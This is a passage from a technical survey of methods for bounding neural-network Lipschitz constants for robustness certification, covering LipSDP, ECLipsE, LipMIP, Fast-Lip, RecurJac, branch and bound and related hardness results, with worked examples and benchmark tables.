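If $b_1 = b_2$, the terms cancel and the true constant is 0. If $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = -1$, only the first unit is on between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, so the slope there is 1 and the true constant is also 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so the product bound is $\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2} = 2$ in both.

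Kuang and colleagues' version has $d$ units with alternating signs. Its product bound is $d$, while the true constant can be 0 or $d/2$ depending on the biases. Any sound method that uses only the weights must therefore give a bound of at least $d/2$, even when the biases make the network's output constant.

### LipSDP turns slope limits into a matrix condition

The product bound uses only the size of the activation's slope. For the two-unit network, it allows one unit to have a slope of 1 and the other a slope of $-1$, which would add up to 2. But ReLU never has a negative slope. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact in a method called LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer and activation slopes between 0 and 1, the method works as follows.

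1. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta$. Let $u_i$ be the resulting change in the input of hidden unit $i$, and $v_i$ the change in its output. The slope restriction means that $v_i$ lies between 0 and $u_i$.
2. Then $v_i$ and $u_i - v_i$ never have opposite signs, so $v_i(u_i - v_i) \ge 0$. For slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the inequality becomes $(v_i - \alpha u_i)(\beta u_i - v_i) \ge 0$.
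3. Multiply each unit's inequality by a number $t_i \ge 0$ and add them up, which gives $\sum_i t_i v_i (u_i - v_i) \ge 0$.
4. Look for multipliers $t_i$ and a number $\rho$ such that, for every $\Delta$ and every $v$,

$$\|W_2 v\|_2^2 + 2\sum_i t_i v_i(u_i - v_i) \le \rho\,\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

For the changes the network can produce, the sum is at least zero, so dropping it leaves $\|W_2 v\|_2^2 \le \rho\|\Delta\|_2^2$. The left side is the squared change in the output, so $\sqrt{\rho}$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

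Since $u = W_1\Delta$, the condition in step 4 contains only squares and products of the entries of $\Delta$ and $v$. It is equivalent to

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T \\ T W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $T$ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers and "$\preceq 0$" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues. The unknowns enter the matrix linearly, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, whose global minimum a solver can find numerically.

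For the two-unit network, $t_1 = t_2 = 1$ turns the left side of step 4 into

$$(v_1 - v_2)^2 + 2v_1(\Delta - v_1) + 2v_2(\Delta - v_2) = \Delta^2 - (\Delta - v_1 - v_2)^2,$$

which never exceeds $\Delta^2$. So $\rho = 1$ works, and the bound is 1 instead of 2. This is exact for biases of 1 and $-1$. For equal biases the true constant is 0, but LipSDP still gives 1, because biases cancel in step 1 and the result must hold for every possible choice of them. Kuang and colleagues show that this can cost a factor proportional to the layer's width, and that the losses can compound from layer to layer.

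For deeper networks, step 3 adds up the inequalities from all layers, and the matrix gains a block for each layer. Fazlyab and colleagues offer one version with a multiplier for every unit and another with a single multiplier per layer, which takes less computation. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling ReLU units affects the per-layer version but not the per-unit version, whose multipliers can adjust to compensate.

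LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ norm. Fazlyab and colleagues convert this bound to other norms using factors that depend on the input's dimension. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of a 784-pixel image, the factor is $\sqrt{784} = 28$, which can make the certificate much weaker.

They also proposed a more accurate version with extra multipliers for pairs of units, but its proof relies on a false lemma, which applies the slope restriction to the difference between two units with the same activation. The lemma fails for ReLU. Suppose one unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from $-3$ to 0. The inputs change by 1 and 3, a difference of $-2$, while the outputs change by 1 and 0, a difference of 1. The ratio of the output difference to the input difference is $-1/2$, which is outside the slope restriction's range of 0 to 1.

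This version therefore does not give proven upper bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that its values almost coincided with a lower bound on the constant, but this is not evidence of tightness, because the values may be lower than the constant itself. The per-unit and per-layer versions do not need the lemma.

### ECLipsE solves the problem one layer at a time

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative available with polynomial-time guarantees, but notes that methods based on it still scale much worse than the product bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* describes LipSDP's computational complexity as exponential in the number of layers, although its own timings look polynomial. On random networks with 60 units per layer, the per-unit version took 3.8 seconds for 5 layers, 28 seconds for 10 and 211 seconds for 20. Each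 doubling of the depth multiplied the time by about 7.5, which is close to cubic growth. If growth were exponential, this factor would increase with every doubling.

Most entries in LipSDP's matrix are zero, because each layer interacts only with its neighbors. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this pattern to compute the same bounds as LipSDP in less time. *ECLipsE* (2024) uses it to replace the large problem with a sequence of small ones.

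Kuang and colleagues explain ECLipsE as a way to choose a new measure of size at each layer. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in the output of layer $k$, and measure its squared size as $\Delta_k^\top M_k \Delta_k$ for some positive definite matrix $M_k$. The algorithm starts with $M_0 = I$, which gives ordinary squared length, and chooses the other matrices so that the size never grows:

$$\Delta_k^\top M_k \Delta_k \le \Delta_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1} \Delta_{k-1}.$$

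To find such a matrix, it uses the inequality from step 3 of LipSDP. With a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ of multipliers, this inequality is

$$\Delta_k^\top \Lambda_k \Delta_k \le \Delta_k^\top \Lambda_k W_k \Delta_{k-1}.$$

Completing the square shows that the right side is at most

$$\Delta_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1} + \tfrac14 \Delta_k^\top \Lambda_k W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k \Delta_k.$$

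Moving the last term to the left gives the required inequality with

$$M_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14 \Lambda_k W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k.$$

At the output, the algorithm finds the largest $F$ for which $M_{K-1} - F\,W_K^\top W_K$ has no negative eigenvalues. The squared change in the output is then at most $1/F$ times the squared change in the input, so the Lipschitz bound is $1/\sqrt{F}$.

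*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* proves that LipSDP's matrix condition holds if and only if the corresponding condition holds at every layer, so splitting the problem by layer does not by itself loosen the bound. However, ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers in turn, using no weights beyond the next layer's, so a choice that is best for the next layer may be poor for the whole network. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast computes one multiplier per layer from a formula instead of optimizing. For the two-unit network, ECLipsE matches LipSDP's bound of 1, while ECLipsE-Fast gives $\sqrt{2}$.

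For Kuang and colleagues' MNIST network, ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement over the product bound in about a tenth of the time. They report that the gap between the rescaled and ECLipsE bounds nearly disappears in other settings, such as when an adaptive optimizer trains the network.

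ECLipsE is designed for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer can be written as a large fully connected layer, but *ECLipsE* leaves more efficient ways of handling convolutional and residual networks to future work.

### Using the region around an input

The methods so far bound the global constant. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* bounds the local constant over a ball around one input by narrowing the limits on each unit's slope, layer by layer.

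In the first layer, a unit's input can differ from its value at the center of the ball by at most the ball's radius times the length of the unit's weight vector. This gives a range of possible inputs. If the whole range is positive, a ReLU unit has a slope of 1, and if the whole range is negative, its slope is 0. Otherwise the limits on its slope remain 0 and 1. The algorithm uses these limits to compute $M_1$, which gives a Lipschitz bound for each unit's input in the second layer, and continues this way through the later layers.

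The values at the center depend on the biases, so this method uses information that the global bounds ignore. Suppose both biases in the two-unit network are 1, and the ball has radius 0.5 around $x = 0$. Both units' inputs stay between 0.5 and 1.5, so both slopes are exactly 1. The network is therefore linear over the ball, and multiplying its weights gives $1 - 1 = 0$, the true constant there.

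The effect can be large when the ball is small. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tested a random 30-layer network with 128 units per layer and leaky ReLU activations, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs. The product bound was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$. The most accurate local variant gave about 940,000 for a ball of radius 1, 85,000 for radius 1/5 and 0.009 for radius 1/25. At radius 1/3125 it gave 0.0015, the same as the gradient norm at the center. The gradient norm is a lower bound on the local constant, so the upper bound was exact up to rounding. The fastest variant, which uses a formula instead of optimization, still gave about 600,000 at that radius.

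The paper also compared global and local methods on 20 random ReLU networks, using a ball of radius 1 for the local bounds. These are the results for two of the networks with 60 units per layer:

| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 25 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2,694 | not reported | 106,596 | not reported |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 1.62 | 211 s | 7.95 | 417 s |
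| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 4.26 | 102 s | 30.6 | 186 s |
| ECLipsE | 4.85 | 37 s | 34.2 | 44 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 24.1 | 0.04 s | 270 | 0.05 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate variant | 3.83 | 55 s | 0.002 | 36 s |

On the 25-layer network, the local bound is thousands of times smaller than LipSDP's global bound. The network may be nearly flat in this ball and steep elsewhere, so LipSDP's bound isn't necessarily loose. On the 20-layer network, the local bound is more than twice as large as the global one, even though a local constant can never exceed the global constant. The same happened on 11 of the 20 networks. In these cases, choosing multipliers one layer at a time loosened the bound more than the local information tightened it. Both bounds are valid over the ball, so a certifier that can run both methods can use the smaller one.

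For larger networks, solving the full LipSDP problem exceeded the one-hour time limit. LipSDP was therefore run on blocks of 10 layers and the results multiplied, which brings back some of the product bound's looseness. On a network with 70 layers of 120 units, the block method took 27 minutes on three processor cores and gave a bound of about 32,000. The most accurate local variant took 24 minutes on one core and gave about 4,800. The fastest variant took 3.4 seconds and gave 28 million, while the product bound was about $8 \times 10^{14}$.

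Random networks are a weak guide to trained ones, so certificates for a trained network are more informative. For an MNIST network trained to have small gradients, the average certified radius over 20 test images was 6.14 times as large with local bounds as with the product bound. This comparison changed both the bounding method and the region the bound covers, so it does not show how much of the gain came from semidefinite programming.

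### Training networks to have a tight product bound

Kuang and colleagues quote seven works, published between 2014 and 2024, that describe the product bound as conservative, loose or too high to be useful. The results above support this view for networks trained without regard to the bound. Kuang and colleagues argue that the bound can become tight if training keeps it small.

In one theoretical example, a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, so the true constant is 1. The product bound is also 1 if every matrix stretches all directions equally, and larger otherwise. Minimizing the product bound while keeping the function fixed therefore recovers the true constant. Large networks usually have many settings of the weights that compute nearly the same function, so training may be able to lower the bound without losing much accuracy. The proof covers only linear networks, so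 for nonlinear networks this is a hypothesis to test.

Penalizing the bound during training is their remedy for matrices that stretch some directions much more than others. For three other causes of looseness, they replaced ReLU with an activation that outputs both $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ for each input $x$:

- **Dead units.** The two slopes are $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, whose squares always add up to 1. The pair can never become insensitive to its input.
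- **Biases.** Since $\sin(x + b) = \sin b\cos x + \cos b\sin x$, the network can express a shift through its weights and needs no biases inside the activation. If two shifted sine waves cancel, the combined weights are zero and the product bound reflects this.
- **Scaling.** Each unit has a trainable scale $\lambda$ and outputs $\lambda\cos(x/\lambda)$ and $\lambda\sin(x/\lambda)$. Changing $\lambda$ changes the function but leaves the activation's Lipschitz constant at 1.

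The method adds the product bound to the training loss with a weight $\mu$. Every 200 steps, it multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so $\mu$ grows when the bound is above the target and shrinks when it is below.

On MNIST, they compared this method with four ReLU designs whose Lipschitz constants meet the target by construction, using ten targets between 10 and 100. The new method had the lowest training loss for the seven targets above 17, and Convex Potential Layers had the lowest for the other three. At a target of 100, the training loss of Sandwich, a design based on LipSDP's matrix condition, was 2.5 times as high as the new method's.

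A ReLU network with the same penalty helps separate the effect of training from that of the activation. At a target of 10, its loss was about six times that of the sine and cosine network and more than seven times that of Sandwich. At the three highest targets, it did slightly better than Sandwich. Penalizing the product bound can therefore be enough when the target is loose, but the new activation makes a large difference when the target is strict.

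These results show that the product bound can be competitive for training, but they provide less evidence about robustness because Kuang and colleagues compared training losses, not certified accuracy. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target. Kuang and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a norm that each network learned. The sine and cosine version had 12% to 24% lower training error than principal component analysis, a standard linear method. The other nonlinear methods did about as well as principal component analysis or worse.

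The approach also requires control over training. Replacing the activation in an existing ReLU network would change its predictions, so certifying it as is means using rescaling or the more compute-intensive semidefinite bounds.

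## Bounds that rely on the on-off structure of ReLU

A tanh unit can have any slope between 0 and 1, while a ReLU unit has a slope of exactly 0 or 1. The product bound and the semidefinite bounds for general activations don't use this difference. Methods that do use it can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a small ReLU network, or bound the local constant of a larger one in seconds.

### One gradient for each activation pattern

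For a fixed activation pattern, a ReLU network is linear, with one diagonal on-off matrix $D_k$ per hidden layer. Its gradient is

$$\nabla h(x)^\top = W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1.$$

Jordan and Dimakis also write this gradient as a sum over paths. A path from an input coordinate to the output contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on, and zero if any unit is off. The coordinate's slope is the sum of these contributions.

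The network $f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ is the earlier two-unit example with biases of 0 and −1. It has four conceivable patterns:

| First unit | Second unit | Slope | Where the pattern occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | $x < 0$ |
| on | off | 1 | $0 < x < 1$ |
| on | on | 0 | $x > 1$ |
| off | on | −1 | nowhere |

The product bound is 2 for any choice of biases. The true global constant is 1, the network's largest slope. Over the interval from 1.5 to 2.5, both units are on and their slopes cancel, so the local constant is 0.

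The impossible pattern doesn't change the bound in this example, because its slope has size 1, like that of a pattern that does occur. But if the second unit's outgoing weight were −3 instead of −1, the slopes in the table would be 0, 1, −2 and −3. The true constant would be 2, not 3, because a slope of −3 would require $x$ to be below 0 and above 1 at once. An exact method therefore has to find which patterns occur and which of those has the largest gradient.

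### Exact computation by mixed-integer programming

Jordan and Dimakis do both at once with LipMIP. It uses mixed-integer programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Earlier researchers had encoded a network's forward pass this way to verify robustness. LipMIP also encodes the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

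1. Find limits $l \le z \le u$ on the input $z$ of every unit over the region, and similar limits on every quantity in the backward pass.
2. Give each unit a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints $z \le ua$ and $z \ge l(1 - a)$. If $z$ is positive, $a$ must be 1, and if $z$ is negative, $a$ must be 0. At a kink, where $z = 0$, both values are possible.
3. Multiply by $a$ in both passes. The unit's output is $az$, and the backward pass multiplies the derivative $v$ arriving from the next layer by $a$. These products are not linear, but linear inequalities can reproduce them exactly. If $v$ lies between $L$ and $U$, then $y = av$ is the only number that satisfies $La \le y \le Ua$ and $v - U(1-a) \le y \le v - L(1-a)$.
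4. Maximize the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, or its $\ell_\infty$ norm for $\ell_1$ perturbations.

The $\ell_2$ norm contains squares, so it does not fit this linear form. Kuang and colleagues list an exact method from 2024 that adds quadratic constraints. For classifiers with many classes, Jordan and Dimakis define a norm on the score vector that equals the largest change in any score or margin, so one run covers every rival class.

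A solver that stops early still returns a valid upper bound. Letting each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives another upper bound, LipLP, which requires only linear programming.

Jordan and Dimakis used exact constants to measure the errors of other methods on two kinds of classifier, each with three hidden layers. The first kind had 60 hidden units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and they computed its constants over $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.1. The second had ten inputs and was trained on synthetic data, and they computed its constants over the whole unit cube. The table gives each method's average error relative to the exact constant and its average time. SeqLip is a heuristic that works on the layers separately.

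| Method | Result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 69.2 s | 0% | 38.8 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
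| LipSDP | see below | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

On the digits, CLEVER's estimate was 37% below the exact Lipschitz constant, so dividing a margin by the estimate would give a radius about 1.6 times as large as dividing it by the exact constant.

Jordan and Dimakis list LipSDP as an upper bound, but they ran the version with multipliers for pairs of units, whose proof relies on a false lemma. Its values were above the exact constants on average in their experiments, but this version isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound.

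LipLP and Fast-Lip did better than LipSDP on the digits but much worse on the synthetic data. Two differences between the tests may explain this. Many units stay on or off throughout the small balls used for the digits, which helps LipLP and Fast-Lip, while far more units can switch over the whole cube used for the synthetic data. Converting LipSDP's $\ell_2$ result to $\ell_\infty$ also multiplied it by 28 for the digits but only by 3.2 for the synthetic data, which has far fewer input coordinates.

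Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the exact constant of a small classifier with two inputs during training. The constant rose over time, and so did the errors of the faster methods. A penalty on squared weights led to a larger constant than no penalty, while training on adversarial perturbations kept it lowest. In tests on other networks, the constant rose only slightly with width but steeply with depth. These networks are tiny, but the result for the weight penalty is another reason to doubt that small weights imply a small Lipschitz constant.

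LipMIP becomes impractical for networks not much larger than this. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) limited it to 1,000 seconds per network in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. With 32 units in each hidden layer, it found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64 units, it ran out of time with an upper bound of 102.6, about three times the product bound of 33.0.

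### Why exact methods are slow

A faster algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) credits Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman with the first hardness result, for the $\ell_2$ constant of a network with one hidden layer, and extends that result to every $\ell_p$ norm.

Jordan and Dimakis proved that the Lipschitz constant is hard even to approximate, by turning a graph problem into a network. The problem is to find a graph's largest independent set, which is the largest group of nodes with no edges between them, and it is known to be hard even to approximate. Their network has one input per node, where 1 means the node is in the set and −1 means it is out. For each node, part of the network switches on only when that node is in and all its neighbors are out, or nearly so. Each part that is on adds 1 to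 the gradient's norm. Two neighboring nodes cannot both have their parts on, so the largest gradient norm is the size of the largest independent set.

It follows that, for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time.

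*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer ReLU network within any multiplicative factor. It is NP-hard to decide whether the output of a two-layer network $h$ with $h(0) = 0$ is ever positive. Applying one more ReLU gives $\max(0, h(x))$. If $h$ is never positive, this function is zero everywhere and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Otherwise its constant is positive. Even an algorithm that is correct only within a factor of a million would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, which would solve the NP-hard problem.

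The problem is easier when the input dimension is small. In a two-layer network, each unit switches on or off across a flat boundary, and $n$ such boundaries cut a $d$-dimensional space into at most about $n^d$ regions. An algorithm can check every region when $d$ is 2 or 3, but not when the input is an image with 784 pixels. The same paper proves that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent of the running time must grow roughly in proportion to $d$.

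Computing the Lipschitz constant can be hard even when there are no impossible on-off patterns to rule out. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) studies two-layer networks whose weights make the output a convex function of the input. For these networks, computing the constant means finding the point of largest norm in a zonotope, the set of all sums of given vectors with each vector scaled by a factor between 0 and 1. The largest norm is always at a corner, and every corner is the gradient of a pattern that occurs for some input, but the number of corners can be enormous.

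### A semidefinite bound for two layers

Relaxations avoid the search by enlarging the set of possibilities to one that is easier to maximize over. For a two-layer network, let $w_{ik}$ be the weight from input $k$ to hidden unit $i$, let $v_i$ be the unit's outgoing weight, and let $s_i$ be 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The largest $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient over all on-off combinations is

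$$\max_{s_i \in \{0, 1\},\; t_k \in \{-1, 1\}} \; \sum_{i,k} t_k\, s_i\, v_i\, w_{ik},$$

because the best signs $t_k$ turn each coordinate of the gradient into its absolute value. According to Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang showed in 2018 that this problem is equivalent to Max-Cut. Max-Cut asks how to divide a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight, and it is NP-hard.

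Raghunathan and her coauthors bounded the maximum with a semidefinite program. Each $s_i$ can be written as $(1 + \sigma_i)/2$, where $\sigma_i$ is 1 or −1. If the constant 1 is treated as another sign variable, every term in the sum is a product of two signs. The relaxation replaces each sign with a vector of length 1 and each product with a dot product. Ordinary signs are a special case of such vectors, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original. A solver can handle the resulting semidefinite program in polynomial time.

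For the example network, the expression to maximize is $t(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)/2$. Its maximum over vectors of length 1 is 1, so the relaxation gives the true global constant. But the relaxation allows every unit to be on or off, so it also gives 1 for the interval from 1.5 to 2.5, where the constant is 0. Zhang and colleagues add that the method requires a lot of computation and applies only to two-layer networks.

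### Fast-Lip takes the worst case over undecided units

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces Fast-Lip, which bounds the Lipschitz constant within the ball around the input and works for any number of layers. Many of the same researchers had developed the CLEVER score, which estimates this constant by sampling. Fast-Lip replaces that estimate with an upper bound. For a two-layer network, Fast-Lip works as follows.

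1. Find the range of each unit's input over the ball, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* does, but with the dual norm of the unit's weights in place of their length.
2. Sort the units into always on, always off and undecided. A unit is undecided if its range includes both positive and negative values.
3. For each input coordinate $k$, add up $v_i w_{ik}$ over the units that are always on. This part of the slope is fixed.
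4. For the largest possible slope, add the positive products $v_i w_{ik}$ of the undecided units. For the smallest, add the negative ones. Keep whichever of the two totals is larger in absolute value.
5. Take the dual norm of the vector of these worst cases.

On the interval from 1.5 to 2.5, both units in the example network are always on, and Fast-Lip gives the exact answer, 0.

Step 4 chooses the worst pattern separately for each coordinate, which can make the bound loose. Consider $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ in a ball around the origin, where both units are undecided. The gradient is $(s_1 - s_2,\; s_1 + s_2)$. The first coordinate has absolute value at most 1 and the second at most 2, so Fast-Lip bounds the $\ell_1$ norm by 3. No pattern reaches both maxima, because the first requires exactly one unit to be on and the second requires both. The $\ell_1$ norm is at most 2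 for any actual pattern.

Deeper networks repeat the procedure layer by layer, with an interval in place of each exact weight product. To bound the units' inputs in later layers, Weng and colleagues enclose each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u - l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

Each layer makes these limits somewhat looser, which leaves more units undecided in the next layer and shrinks the certified radii. The table gives averages over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the attacker's target. The networks had 1,024 or 2,048 units per layer.

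| Network | Fast-Lip, $\ell_\infty$ | Product bound, $\ell_\infty$ | Attack, $\ell_\infty$ | Fast-Lip, $\ell_2$ | Product bound, $\ell_2$ | Attack, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0251 | 0.0026 | 0.129 | 0.590 | 0.402 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.0124 | 0.00007 | 0.148 | 0.270 | 0.102 | 2.04 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0026 | 0.00001 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.177 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0003 | below 0.00001 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.95 |
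| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00007 | below 0.00001 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00008 | below 0.00001 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.0003 | 0.97 |

The size of the perturbations that attacks found on MNIST barely changed with depth, while Fast-Lip's $\ell_\infty$ radius fell by a factor of almost ten from two layers to four. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the product bound certified a larger radius than Fast-Lip on two of the deeper networks, although the product bound uses no information about the input.

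Much of the gap between Fast-Lip's radius and the perturbations found by attacks comes from the looseness of Fast-Lip's bound, though some may come from attacks missing the smallest adversarial perturbation. On MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, the minimum adversarial perturbation, computed with an exact solver, was 2.9 times Fast-Lip's radius with two layers and 4.8 times with three.

Weng and colleagues also used the parallel lines to bound the margin without computing a Lipschitz constant. This method, Fast-Lin, certified an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0082 on the four-layer MNIST network, about three times Fast-Lip's. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, including Fast-Lin, can approximate the minimum $\ell_1$ perturbation of a network with $n$ units within a factor of about $\ln n$.

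Fast-Lip's sorting step assumes that each unit's slope is 0 or 1, so the derivation does not cover tanh or sigmoid, whose slopes vary continuously. Also, as the ball grows, more units can be either on or off within it. Once every unit can be either, the bound no longer depends on the input.

### RecurJac keeps track of cancellations

Zhang and colleagues designed RecurJac to handle activations other than ReLU and to reduce how much the bounds loosen with depth. It requires only that an activation's slope is never negative and has an upper limit. For each unit, it converts the range of inputs into a range of slopes. An undecided ReLU has slopes from 0 to 1, while a sigmoid whose input stays between 2 and 3 has slopes from about 0.045 to 0.105.

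The improvement at depth comes from cancellations that interval bounds don't capture. Suppose an input coordinate feeds two units with weights 1 and −1, and both units are always on and have identical outgoing weights. Their effects cancel, so this part of the derivative is exactly 0. Fast-Lip keeps only an interval for the output's derivative with respect to each unit. If that interval runs from 1 to 2 for both units, Fast-Lip can only bound their combined effect between $1 - 2 = -1$ and $2 - 1 = 1$.

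RecurJac first checks whether the output's derivative with respect to a unit always has the same sign. If it does, the unit's worst-case slope is its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of the incoming weight. The algorithm fixes the slope at that value and multiplies the weights on either side of the unit together, which merges two layers into one. In the example, the combined weights are 0, so the bound accounts for the cancellation. The algorithm then applies the same step to the shorter network. For a network with $H$ layers, the recursion takes at most $H$ times as much computation as Fast-Lip.

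In tests on networks with up to ten layers, RecurJac's local constants were up to 100 times smaller than Fast-Lip's, and its advantage was greatest for small balls. For a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with up to 2,048 units per layer, computing each constant took 10.5 seconds on one processor core.

Zhang and colleagues also found a better way to turn local constants into a certified radius. Let $L(t)$ be the margin's local constant over the ball of radius $t$. Within a distance $R$, the margin can fall by at most

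$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt,$$

which is never more than $R\,L(R)$. In the earlier example of a margin that falls slowly for the first 0.5 units and steeply after that, the best certificate from a single ball was 0.5. The integral reaches the full margin of 2 only at $R = 0.65$, the true distance to the boundary. In practice, a sum over 30 steps that overestimates the integral keeps the certificate valid.

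When both methods used this formula, RecurJac certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.024 against randomly chosen classes on an undefended four-layer MNIST network, compared with 0.019 for Fast-Lip. On a network trained on adversarial perturbations, RecurJac certified 0.086 and Fast-Lip 0.053.

### Bounding the gradient with sloped lines

Shi and colleagues tightened RecurJac's treatment of undecided units whose derivative can have either sign. Let $J$ be the output's derivative with respect to such a unit, somewhere between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$. Multiplying it by a slope between 0 and 1 gives a result between $\min(J, 0)$ and $\max(J, 0)$. RecurJac encloses this result between the constants $L$ and $U$. Shi and colleagues enclose it between two sloped lines:

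$$\frac{L\,(U - J)}{U - L} \;\le\; \text{slope} \times J \;\le\; \frac{U\,(J - L)}{U - L}.$$

If $J$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the constants are 3 apart and the lines are only 1.5 apart. Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of lines is tighter. Because the lines depend on $J$, the algorithm can propagate them back through the earlier layers and keep some of the dependence between coordinates that intervals discard.

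They combined this with branch and bound. The algorithm picks an undecided unit and computes one bound for the inputs where it is on and another for those where it is off. The larger of the two is a valid bound for the whole ball. The algorithm then repeatedly splits the case with the largest bound until time runs out or no undecided units remain.

On the 64-unit network on which LipMIP had failed, this gave a bound of 16.3 in 14 seconds. For a three-layer MNIST network, the average bound was 688 without splitting and 397 with about 50 seconds of splitting, compared with 1,091 for RecurJac. On an MNIST convolutional network, a minute of splitting lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459.

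The method also handled six-layer convolutional networks, which earlier local methods could not:

| Six-layer network | Product bound | RecurJac's relaxation | Sloped lines | Time for sloped lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 | 137 s |

Even the best of these bounds may be far too large for certification. They apply to the whole score vector in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the margin between two scores can shrink at up to twice the stated rate. On the CIFAR-10 network, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.000005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1/800 of a single brightness step (1/255).

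### Exact methods in 2025 and 2026

More recent exact methods also split the problem into cases and are designed to examine as few as possible. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) computes a network's linear pieces only as needed. The method combines exact gradients on the finished pieces with upper bounds on the rest, so it can give lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant at any time. The two bounds are equal once the finished pieces cover the region.

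*ExLipBaB* (2026) extends exact branch and bound to other piecewise linear activations, such as GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units. It can also compute the global Lipschitz constant by starting from the whole input space instead of a ball. Its tests include ReLU and GroupSort networks trained on the absolute value function, a much smaller task than image classification.

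In their 2026 overview of the field, Kuang and colleagues describe the exact methods as exponential-time algorithms. They note that bound propagation becomes uninformative over large regions, but that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the local constant as accurately as desired over sufficiently small balls. For a ReLU network, this is because if the ball is so small that every unit stays either on or off throughout it, the network is linear inside the ball and a single gradient gives the exact constant.

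## What ReLU networks cannot certify through a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound can be too large because the method that computed it is crude, in which case a better method gives a better certificate for the same network. The bound can also be too large because no ReLU network computes the desired function with a tight bound. The network then has to be trained to compute a different function.

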